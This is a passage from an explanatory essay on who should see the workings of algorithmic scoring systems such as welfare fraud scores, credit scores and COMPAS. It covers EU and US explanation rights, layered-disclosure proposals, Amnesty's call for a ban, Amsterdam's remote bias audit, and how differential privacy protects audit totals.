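The drivers won much more on appeal. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings. In one, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had wrongly rejected requests about how it matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated average ratings. The answers had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. Metikoš adds that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the "weight" of each at an aggregate level. The judges let the companies withhold some details to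 protect trade secrets, but not everything.

Uber presumably applies the same factors and weights to many drivers. Any driver who receives them can pass them on, so one person's right of access can make part of the rule public. The CJEU later suggested telling people how different data would have changed their own result, which reveals less of the rule in each answer.

Another appeal ruling concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement, as Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Uber had not heard the drivers' side, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered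 it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The Amsterdam judges limited the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by computer. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

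The CJEU narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the judges held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with someone. A company therefore can't avoid the GDPR's rules simply by buying the score from somebody else. The ruling's effect on a fraud score that sends a person's file to an investigator is less clear. Cnaf's statement that human inspectors decide whom to check could matter in a dispute over such a score, but so could the minutes suggesting that the inspectors check nearly everyone at the top of the list.

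### The AI Act's right to an explanation

When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the draft AI Act gave the people affected no right to an explanation. The final Act added one in Article 86. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

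The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits, but the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. EU and national laws can also restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article therefore covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, but several of its limits concern fraud and policing, where people are most likely to face suspicion without knowing why.

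The right has little practical force yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament announced that it had approved changes to simplify the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus package (*AI Act*, 2026). The changes postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, benefits, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people will probably have difficulty relying on it before December 2027.

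### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, the lender must name the main factors that actually counted against her, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

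According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived there long enough. If the lender relied on a score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score. Neither Regulation B nor the Act requires the lender to publish its formula.

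A letter to Anna in this style might list "addiction treatment, recent move, missed appointment". She would learn what had counted, but not whether correcting her address would have changed the decision, so in that respect the letter would be less useful than the explanation the CJEU suggested. But American applicants are entitled to reasons whether a computer or a loan officer refused them, so they don't have to prove that no human was involved.

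California has written broader rules under its Consumer Privacy Act. They apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in important decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. People can ask why the business used the technology, how it processed their information and what the outcome was. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

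Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, or information that would weaken its defences against fraud or security incidents. The second exception reflects the argument that people could use such information to game the system. But the business decides what falls under the exceptions, at least until a regulator investigates, and could easily overuse them, for example to hide facts that nobody could change. The Act also doesn't apply to government agencies, such as a public benefits office in California. It leaves out much of the financial data that federal privacy law already covers.

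### What goes to authorities and courts

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not explain its score properly without revealing trade secrets. Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever an answer would compromise a trade secret. The expert's list of other people's scores raised a similar problem, since those people had a right to privacy. The Vienna court therefore asked whether the firm could show such material only to an authority or a court, an arrangement it called a "black box".

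The CJEU held that if a company believes its answer to a person's request contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much of the material the person may see. The CJEU also held that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't fix the result of this weighing in advance for every case.

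The procedure takes the decision about secrecy away from the company that benefits from it. It also lets someone check an explanation against evidence that the person judged may never see. In CK's case, an official could compare her score with other people's to find out whether the firm had described its method truthfully, while keeping those other scores confidential. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work and binds their staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

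But the person judged has to trust whoever does the checking, and CK had reason to be sceptical. The City of Vienna accepted the firm's answer even though it conflicted with the refusal, and the contradiction was found only when a court examined the case with an expert's help. The CJEU's ruling also came more than five years after her first court victory, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

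EU trade secrets law allows a less closed arrangement in some lawsuits. A judge can restrict documents and hearings to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, then release a version of the judgment with the secrets removed. The law was written for disputes about stolen or misused trade secrets, so it doesn't automatically cover a request for an explanation. But it shows that a court can protect a secret without excluding the person whose case depends on it.

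The AI Act also lets the national authorities that enforce it demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if tests and documents have not been enough and the authorities need the code to check whether the system complies. They must keep what they learn confidential.

### What the public can see

People whom a system has never judged have far fewer rights. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must keep a public database of high-risk systems. Companies that supply these systems must register each one's purpose and briefly describe its inputs and how it works. Public bodies that use such a system must also register and summarize their assessment of how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The entry for the benefits office's system might describe it as using housing and health records to look for incorrect payments, but would not have to include the 8 points for addiction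 treatment.

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries in this section contain less information than the public ones, because Article 49 leaves out both the description of inputs and logic and the summary of the rights assessment. An authority that wants to know what a border system counts against travellers has to request that information separately.

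In the United States, a statute protects the tax authority's audit formula from disclosure. Under Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, no law requires the release of "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination" or of the data used to develop them, which includes the formula's training data. This protection applies only if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment, collection, or enforcement.

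This secrecy applies to taxpayers as well as to the general public. Someone who faces an audit has no right to learn which entry on her return raised suspicion, but she does have the right to see the grounds for any extra tax the agency demands afterwards and to contest it. Withholding the reasons for suspicion is easier to defend when the investigation itself does little harm. For a Rotterdam welfare recipient whose laundry an inspector looked through, being able to contest the final decision would not have made up for the visit.

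### Changes to the GDPR still under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a second part of the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR to simplify the rules and save money. The EU has not yet adopted it. According to Turki, the proposal would give organisations more grounds to resist an access request when someone wants the data for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber and Ola drivers might have faced that objection under these rules. Computer Weekly reported in *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* that the district court in their case did not consider it an abuse of rights to use the data for collective bargaining.

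The proposal would also make fully automated decisions easier to justify. At present, if a human could have made the decision equally well, that can count as evidence that automation was not necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough by itself to show automation was unnecessary. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec applied these changes to four past cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position. This is a prediction by researchers at a trade union body about how judges would read a text that may still change.

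The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data that could be used to identify someone would not always count as personal. This could have weakened protection for records without names, such as Rotterdam's. The EU's member states rejected the change when they agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Final talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in early October, and in mid-November Parliament was still discussing the proposal. For now, the access rights that CK and the drivers used remain in force.

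### Conclusions about groups

The GDPR's right of access belongs to individuals, so it is poorly suited to finding out how a system treats a group. Even from a perfect explanation, Anna would learn only that her addiction treatment had decided her case, not how often the office flags people who have had treatment, or that 94% of them are honest. The list of scores that the Vienna expert asked for would have come closer to showing how the system treated a group, because it covered other people. Under the CJEU's ruling, though, an authority or court might examine such a list to resolve CK's case without ever showing it to her.

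The GDPR directly restricts some judgments about groups. A fully automated decision may not rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person explicitly consents or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. That would give Anna a strong argument against the 8 points if the office's computer made the decision alone. But poverty and a recent house move are not on the list of sensitive data, so the rule would do little to protect recent movers or the low-income families whose scores the French benefits fund raised.

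American mortgage law reveals more about how groups fare. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many lenders to report each application, including the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex and whether the lender approved the loan. Regulators receive the full records, while the public gets a version without credit scores or exact addresses and with ages in ranges. Anyone can use the public version to compare refusal rates between groups, but without the scores, outsiders can't fully tell whether a difference reflects the applicants' finances or unfair treatment. Regulators can investigate further.

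None of these laws gives a group much say over publication. The benefits office's points table contains no personal data, so the GDPR would not normally stop the office from publishing it, even though readers might think worse of everyone who has been treated for addiction. Recovering addicts also have no general right to make the office publish the figures that would address that suspicion. The summary of a rights assessment in the AI Act's public database could include such figures, but the Act doesn't require the office to report how often it wrongly flags each group.

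## Who should see which part of the system?

European and American laws already give different people different amounts of information about scoring systems, but legislators wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes. Supporters of layered disclosure want to plan who sees what, based on what each audience needs to hold a system's owner to account and what else it could do with the information.

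The law professor Frank Pasquale called this approach qualified transparency in his book *The Black Box Society* (2015). For him, disclosure meant deciding how much to reveal, to whom and how soon. A company could give a few outside experts a thorough account of its system and give the public a shorter or later one. In 2014, he and Danielle Keats Citron proposed giving the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, access to credit-scoring systems. Most scoring systems would face an audit twice a year, and those with a record of trouble would get closer monitoring.

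### De Laat's four objections to full openness

De Laat began by assuming that everyone should see everything, then tested that assumption against four objections. Published data can expose people's private lives. A published rule can have perverse effects, especially gaming. Competitors can copy the rule. And the public may gain little, because hardly anyone can follow a complicated model.

These objections don't apply to a site like TripAdvisor, which ranks hotels by guest reviews. The reviews are meant to be public, and a hotel that learns that cleanliness counts will clean its rooms. The formula is a simple weighted sum. Visitors also have little reason to trust a ranking if the formula is secret. The objections matter once a system relies on indirect clues. De Laat explains that clean rooms are part of what makes a hotel good, whereas a history of credit card use is only a clue to whether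 someone will repay a loan.

De Laat concluded that, at least for the time being, only oversight bodies should see everything, and he thought they needed to see it all together. An inspector who got the invented benefits office's points table without the investigations behind it could not tell whether the 8 points for addiction treatment reflected fraud or investigators' habits. He also wanted organisations to prefer models that people can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate, because an inspector learns little from a model they can't understand.

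### Audit transparency and operational transparency

Eli Talbert, a data scientist at US Special Operations Command writing in a personal capacity, made a similar distinction in *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Audit transparency means showing regulators a system's design, training data and results, while operational transparency means showing the decision criteria to the people the system judges. Talbert thinks regulators often choose between the two by default because they call both "transparency".

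He considers operational transparency risky when three conditions hold:

1. People have strong incentives to get a better result from the system.
2. They have the technical ability to work out how the inputs affect the decision.
3. What the system measures differs from what it is supposed to achieve.

Credit scores and search rankings meet all three conditions, and both have created industries that raise scores and rankings without improving the borrower or the web page. The benefits office meets them too, because claimants need the money, anybody can add up three numbers, and a finding of fraud is not the same as actual fraud. Talbert would therefore show the points table to regulators but not to claimants.

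But the test is very easy to meet, because nearly every scoring system measures something other than its real goal, and people usually care about the result. The test also omits one of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for gaming, that people can change the facts. A simple score based on age and past convictions could meet all three of Talbert's conditions, even though no defendant can change their age or erase a conviction after reading the formula.

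Talbert accepts that secrecy has drawbacks. He thinks people should know that an algorithm was involved and what general kinds of information it used, and should have a meaningful way to challenge the result. For researchers, he suggests copying the US Census Bureau's research data centres, where approved researchers work in secure surroundings with restricted data that is not released to the public.

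He would also make organisations report statistically significant differences between groups, but only to regulators. His argument about gaming doesn't support that restriction, since someone trying to game the system couldn't learn from such figures what to change. Cofone and Strandburg would publish such figures, and their scheme depends on their publication.

### Why an organisation's reasons for secrecy may be self-serving

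Cofone and Strandburg (2026) are as wary of the organisation as of the people it judges. They borrow an idea from economics, in which an agent acts for a principal who can't observe everything the agent does. They treat the public as the principal and the organisation that scores people as the agent. This includes private lenders, landlords and employers, because discrimination and consumer laws require them to serve public aims as well as their own.

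An organisation can choose a crude rule because much of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. Cofone and Strandburg cite findings that between 99.4% and 99.9% of the predictions from PredPol, a program that told police where to expect crime, were false alarms, depending on the type of crime. They argue that a police department will complain if the program misses a crime, but not if it sends officers to the wrong place. An employer with plenty of good applicants loses little by wrongly rejecting some of them. Amazon developed a hiring program that disadvantaged women, probably because the company had trained it on its own past hiring.

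The same conflict arises when outsiders ask to see the system. Disclosure can bring the organisation lawsuits, embarrassment and extra work, while most of the benefits go to other people. No office would admit wanting secrecy to hide careless work, so it would cite the risk of cheating or the need to protect trade secrets, whether or not that was the real reason. Trade secrecy is an especially weak excuse for a government office that built its own system, since the public paid for it and the office has no competitors.

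This is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular claim is false. In the Kenyan phone experiment, publishing the rules did make them less accurate, and the researchers had nothing to hide.

### What the published figures would lead to

Cofone and Strandburg would make organisations publish an error profile, how their decisions are distributed across groups, how they estimated the errors, and how well the training and test data represent the population. Designers would have to calculate the error profile, and organisations would have to obtain it before using the system. Policymakers might ban organisations without such figures from continuing to use the system.

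The figures would then help decide how much more to disclose:

| Error profile | What Cofone and Strandburg infer | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Few mistakes of either kind, in every group | the designer probably did a good job | publish the details, unless a company needs to recover its investment or can show an unusual risk of gaming |
| Many mistakes of both kinds | the design was probably careless or self-serving | publish nearly everything |
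| A moderate number of mistakes, similar in kind and across groups | the designer may have saved money sensibly, or neglected the work | publish what people can't game, and let an outside body check the rest |
| A moderate number of mistakes, but lopsided or uneven between groups | the organisation must explain the pattern | if it can't, require more disclosure in stages |

They would worry less about gaming an accurate system because accurate criteria are usually hard to fake. Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. If it asks for five years of volunteering at 10 hours a week, hardly anyone will do that just to get the job. If it asks for 10 hours in total, many people will, but 10 hours would be a poor sign of devotion even if nobody knew the rule. Some accurate criteria are easy to evade, though. Police may be able to identify gang members very accurately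 by watching a hideout, until the gang finds out and moves.

A system can be justified in making one kind of mistake more often than another. Wrongly refusing food aid to a hungry family does more harm than wrongly giving it to one that could manage, so a food aid programme should make more mistakes of the second kind. It is harder to defend a system whose mistakes differ between groups. Cofone and Strandburg's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend, and more often wrongly predicted that white defendants wouldn't.

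A gap between groups can also arise when a score works equally well for both. Suppose a fraud score catches half the cheats in each group, and 30% of the people it flags in each group are cheats. If 6% of one group and 2% of the other commit fraud, the score wrongly flags 7.4% of honest people in the first group and 2.4% in the second. Cofone and Strandburg would let the office rebut the suspicion, but would still make it explain the gap. That seems fair, because the 6% may come from investigators looking harder at that group.

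They also suggest comparing an organisation's fear of gaming with its record. If it already lets many undeserving people through and does little about it, it has a weak case for secrecy on the grounds that gaming would let more through. This comparison could be misleading for fraud scores, because an office that can carry out only 1,000 investigations a year will miss most cheats however seriously it takes the problem.

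If an organisation's explanation doesn't satisfy the public or a regulator, its next disclosures become more detailed. They might start with a general description of the method and data sources, then move to code with sensitive parts removed. The most detailed material could go to independent auditors bound by confidentiality agreements, an expert agency, or a court that limits who may read it. Trade unions and public interest groups could also examine a system on behalf of the people it assesses. The CJEU has already allowed something similar for individual requests, by letting an authority or court see material that the person making the request may not see.

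Cofone and Strandburg weigh gaming and the loss of trade secrets as the two main drawbacks of disclosure. They don't include stigma or the risk that a neighbour will work out someone's medical history. De Laat's list does include privacy, so a scheme meant to protect the people judged would have to combine the two lists.

### The layers in the benefits office

The table below is an illustration. It applies these ideas to the invented benefits office and does not describe any real scheme.

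| Who | What they see | What this could expose | What would open the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | what the score predicts, the general kinds of records it uses, and its errors and flags by group | groups that the office often flags, and individuals if a group is very small | missing error figures, or a gap between groups that the office can't explain |
| Anna | her own facts, which of them decided the result, and how to correct a mistake | her treatment, if someone else reads the letter, and parts of the rule, if claimants compare letters | an explanation that doesn't fit the result, or a mistake the office won't correct |
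| An auditor | the points table, the threshold, the code and the past investigations, in confidence | many claimants' files, if the auditor is careless | a serious fault that the office denies or refuses to fix |
| A court | whatever the auditor saw that matters to the case, and other claimants' scores if necessary | other claimants' records, to the judge and perhaps the parties | a ruling that the office's secrecy is unjustified, after which it must publish more |

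The public layer works only if the office reports on the right groups. Figures for sex, age and nationality could look balanced even if the office flagged honest claimants treated for addiction far more often than anyone else. Reporting on those claimants separately would reveal the problem, but readers could then guess that the office counts treatment against people. An auditor could check many more groups in private and publish figures only for those with an unexplained gap. This might still create some stigma, but readers would also learn about the office's mistakes.

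Anna's layer is hard to keep separate from the others, because the rule is so short that claimants could reconstruct most of it by comparing their letters. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would be much harder to reconstruct, but a claimant would also find it harder to tell whether an explanation of them was true.

The 8 points for treatment would probably fail an audit. Once the office decides to remove them, it no longer has to worry about gaming, so Cofone and Strandburg would see little reason to keep them secret. To limit the stigma for recovering addicts, the office could remove the points first, then tell the people it had flagged and publish the old weight along with the number of honest people it had put under suspicion.

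### The case for publishing a simple formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that courts should use formulas everyone can read, which would make many of these arrangements unnecessary. In the studies they cite, even the most powerful machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than very simple rules. One such rule predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using this rule, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it.

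COMPAS shows what can go wrong without such a formula. Its owner, Northpointe, published a guide for practitioners that gave an equation for its violence score but not the weights. The equation implied that risk changes by the same amount with each year of age, but data from Florida suggested a more complicated relationship. When Rudin and colleagues pointed this out, the company replied that the equation was an informal description. The news organisation ProPublica also lacked the formula when it investigated COMPAS, though it had the scores and the later arrests. Rudin and colleagues believe it wrongly concluded that COMPAS depended on race in ways that age and criminal history could not explain.

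The COMPAS case shows a serious problem for any scheme that starts with error figures. The figures showed an uneven pattern and led people to demand an explanation, which is what Cofone and Strandburg want such figures to do. But researchers were still arguing about the cause years later, and a published formula would have quickly settled much of the argument.

Rudin and colleagues give practical reasons too. Typing errors can change a defendant's score, and a defendant who doesn't know how the score works may never notice. In Broward County, Florida, officials used a score designed for parole when deciding whom to release before trial. Judges also need the weights. If a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme that the score ignores, a judge who can't see how much age or past offences count can't weigh the programme against them. The judge must then either disregard the score or let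 a secret calculation largely determine the decision.

Simplicity can protect privacy. COMPAS collects 137 pieces of information, including some about other people, such as whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested. The violence score uses at most 26 of them. Rudin and colleagues would collect only essential information, which protects relatives better than keeping the extra information confidential could.

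Supporters of layered disclosure can accept most of this for courts, where simple formulas rely mainly on facts that defendants can't change. The benefits office is a harder case. Its rule is already very simple, and that simplicity allows Anna's neighbour to work out that she has had treatment and could lead another claimant to avoid treatment.

But Rudin and colleagues reply that many models often predict about equally well, so an organisation can look for one that is also simple or fair. If a rule without addiction treatment catches as many cheats, the office loses nothing by switching to it and publishing it. If no such rule exists, the office has to defend its use of medical records openly, which it should arguably have to do anyway. Layers are most useful where every accurate rule depends on facts that people can easily fake.

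### The case for a ban

All these proposals assume that the system may keep scoring people while outsiders inspect it. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) rejects that assumption for policing, migration and social security. It calls for a ban on systems that assess how likely people are to break a law or rule, whether a machine found the criteria or officials wrote them, and even if a human makes the final decision. The ban would make it illegal to develop, sell or use the benefits office's points table.

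Governments use stand-ins for fraud, such as honest mistakes on claims. Amnesty reviewed 133 peer-reviewed publications and concluded that these stand-ins are too unreliable and biased to predict who will commit fraud. Removing nationality or postcode from the data doesn't solve the problem, because spending patterns, living arrangements and missed medical appointments can reveal the same information.

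Its strongest argument would apply even to a fairly accurate score. When the office selects Anna, it treats her as a suspect because she resembles other people, not because of anything she did. The harm begins when it selects her, so a careful inspector who later clears her comes too late to prevent it, and disclosure would only let her read why she was selected. Investigators will also find more violations in the groups they check more often, and a new system may then learn from those findings.

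Under human rights law, unequal treatment on protected grounds needs a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty International concludes that these systems can't meet this standard, because the harm is severe and governments haven't shown that the predictions reduce fraud or crime. Amnesty argues that finding more violations than random selection isn't enough, since it doesn't prove that fewer people commit them. It proposes alternatives including simpler procedures, guidance in plain language, help desks and well-designed random checks.

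An office that selects people at random can publish its whole rule without exposing anyone or helping anyone cheat. But if Rotterdam's model found 50% more violations per check than random selection did, the city would have had to check about 1,500 people at random to find as many violations as in 1,000 flagged cases. About 500 more people who had done nothing wrong would have been checked, though everyone would have had the same chance of being selected.

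Amnesty would reject this way of counting, because it holds that a higher detection rate can't justify treating marginalised groups differently. It also points out that many "violations" are mistakes, which clearer forms might prevent. But it says that governments should base fraud investigations only on concrete evidence about the individual, which a random draw doesn't provide. Random checks are consistent with that recommendation only if they are mild, such as a request for a bank statement, and don't treat the person as a suspect.

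Someone who favours layers could reply that each case should be decided on the evidence. Cofone and Strandburg's scheme can also lead to a ban if a system's owner can't produce an error profile. Much of the evidence against these systems came from particular disclosures, including Rotterdam's and the French benefits fund's. And if an office drops its score but lets officials choose whom to investigate, the officials will use unwritten criteria, which are harder to inspect. Rudin and colleagues make this argument about judges, whose unaided decisions they expect to be more biased and less consistent than a good formula's.

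That reply is weaker for welfare than for courts. A judge has to decide whether to release a defendant, with or without a score, but a benefits office can randomly choose whom to investigate. The case for a ban is therefore strongest where random checks are practical and an investigation does serious harm. For systems outside its proposed ban, Amnesty International wants more openness than Talbert does, including public registers and, where applicable, the source code.

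### When the auditor can't be trusted

Under layered disclosure, people must rely on someone else's inspection. An auditor who depends on the organisation for fees has a reason to be lenient, and an agency may grow close to the businesses it regulates or lack the staff to understand what they send it. An authority can also fail without any corruption, as the City of Vienna did in handling CK's complaint about her credit score.

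Cofone and Strandburg concede that every intermediary is another agent whose interests may differ from the public's, and they suggest choosing intermediaries to suit the case. A government agency is best suited to checking private companies, since it would be a poor judge of its own government. Independent auditors can examine both companies and governments, if someone monitors who funds the auditors. Representatives of the people judged should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to them. Intermediaries may need to understand both data science and the field in question, such as welfare or lending, and few people know both.

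Some critics conclude that the public should see the criteria because regulators so often fail to act. Talbert answers that publication only shifts enforcement to people who aren't accountable for the outcome. He would give auditors the authority to inspect private models, and he would strengthen people's rights to challenge decisions. But building a competent regulator takes years, and in the meantime his proposal would leave the evidence of unequal treatment with the body that had failed to act on it. Publishing error figures is a safeguard against that, since anyone can then ask why the regulator has done nothing about them.

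Contesting a decision is a separate problem. A claimant who learns only that the office used "housing and health records" can't tell whether it has the wrong address for her. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the British civil liberties group Liberty calls for both protections in police systems: a traceable record of how each decision was reached, and enough information for anyone affected to understand the decision and challenge it. Anna's letter would meet the second demand in her own case, allowing her to correct her address or argue that the office had no right to use her medical history.

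To show how the office treats everyone with her history, a claimant would need the results for other claimants and either the rule itself or a representative who had seen it. A good layered scheme would therefore let a claimants' organisation ask for an audit, choose the groups the auditor examines, and take the findings to court. If the office alone can hire the auditor and decide what to test, claimants are right to want the points table instead.

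## How can an auditor test a system without exposing the people in it?

Even an auditor chosen by claimants needs evidence about real people, because only past cases show whom a system wrongly flags. Rotterdam mistakenly released thousands of rows of this data to a newsroom. Amsterdam let the same newsroom test its welfare model without handing over anyone's file.

### Amsterdam's remote tests

In January 2023 the journalists asked Amsterdam for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model the city was developing to flag welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city complied at once. It shared several versions of the model that the journalists could test on invented applicants. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' files, so the journalists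 designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and sent back only totals.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city divided applicants in eight ways, by gender, citizenship, age and parenthood, and returned four counts for each group: people rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly cleared and wrongly cleared. It did this for three datasets and for the model before and after an attempt to correct its bias.

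Four counts are enough to calculate several different error rates. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

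The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks worse for Dutch ones. A city that wanted to look fair could have returned only the last row, so auditors should ask for counts rather than a rate someone else chose. By these counts, 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The test data therefore probably contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than an ordinary month would.

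The city gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the gap between nationalities. In 2023 it tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at selecting them. Amsterdam stopped the pilot that November, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

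Outsiders chose some of the groups to test, including applicants with children, whom the city had not checked. The journalists found that the model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that correcting the bias by nationality had widened this gap. Someone who relied on the city's public description would have learned much less. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official entry last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating most groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do.

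### What the journalists could not check

Lighthouse Reports' journalists had no way to rerun the tests, so Amsterdam could have sent them invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports.

They were more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test cases, which matters because a model usually looks more accurate on cases it was trained on. The new figures for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

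The totals covered one trait at a time. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The journalists could combine traits freely in Rotterdam, where they had the rows, but in Amsterdam they would have had to request a new test for each combination. Totals for smaller groups also reveal more about the people in them.

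### How two totals can reveal one person

Suppose the benefits office answers questions about how many people it flagged but never about individuals. An auditor asks about Anna's street, and the office replies that it flagged 12 of the 40 claimants there. Anna is the only one of the 40 who has moved in the past year. The auditor then asks about the claimants who have not moved, and the office replies that it flagged 11 of 39. The office must have flagged Anna, though neither question named her.

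Computer scientists call this differencing. A rule against reporting on groups smaller than 10 would not prevent it, because both groups are much larger than that. The office would have to compare every question with all the earlier ones, including questions from other auditors who might share their answers.

Hamman, Chen and Dutta showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) that fairness figures can leak in the same way. In their example, a bank's developers may not see applicants' race or gender. A separate compliance team has that information and tells the developers only how far each model's acceptance rates differ between groups. The developers submit two models that make the same decisions, except that the second accepts one more person. If the test data contain 600 men and 400 women, men's lead in acceptance rates rises by 0.17 percentage points if that person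 is a man and falls by 0.25 if the person is a woman, so the developers can work out the person's gender. The two models are almost equally accurate, so the second request would not look odd.

The developers could repeat this to work out which group each person in the data belongs to. If one group is very small, they need far fewer questions than there are people. An auditor who sends modified models to a city for testing could do the same. But a city that can refuse any test it considers risky can also refuse tests that might embarrass it.

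### Adding noise to the totals

The office can avoid judging each question by adding a small random error to every answer. This is a simple form of differential privacy, the method that can also protect training data. For counts, the office can draw the error from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are the most likely:

probability density of an error x = 1 ÷ (2b) × e^(−|x| ÷ b)

The errors have a standard deviation of √2 × b, where b is the scale. One person can change a count by at most 1, so setting b = 1 ÷ ε gives the privacy guarantee for a chosen ε. When ε is 1, b is also 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.4 people.

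After this change, the auditor might hear that the office flagged 13 people on Anna's street and 11 among those who hadn't moved, or 10 and 12. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the office had flagged Anna could become at most 73% sure after seeing the noisy count that includes her. If ε is 0.1, that limit falls to 52.5%, but the standard deviation of the noise grows to 14 people.

An error of 1.4 people is 0.35 percentage points in a group of 400 but 14 points in a group of 10. Figures for such a small group would be unreliable even without the noise. If a system wrongly flags 44% of honest people in the long run, chance alone gives the rate among 10 of them a standard deviation of about 16 points, compared with 2.5 points among 400. The noise therefore adds little to the uncertainty from chance in the large group, but it makes a poor estimate considerably worse in the small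 one.

The noise has to grow if the auditor asks many questions. Someone who gets 100 answers to the same question, each with new noise, can average them and remove most of the error, so the office must set a total limit on ε and divide it among the answers. Amsterdam's eight groupings and two versions of the model would put each applicant in 16 sets of counts. If a total ε of 1 is divided equally among them, each count has a standard deviation of about 23 people, or 5.7 points in a group of 400. An 18-point gap like the one between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants might still be visible, but a five-point gap would not.

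In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher tested how well audits work with different kinds of data. They trained one model on the records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and another on the health insurance records of 221,702 New Yorkers, then simulated audits for racial bias. Audits using noisy totals were reliable with more than 5,000 people even when ε was only 0.05, but with 1,000 people ε had to be about 0.5.

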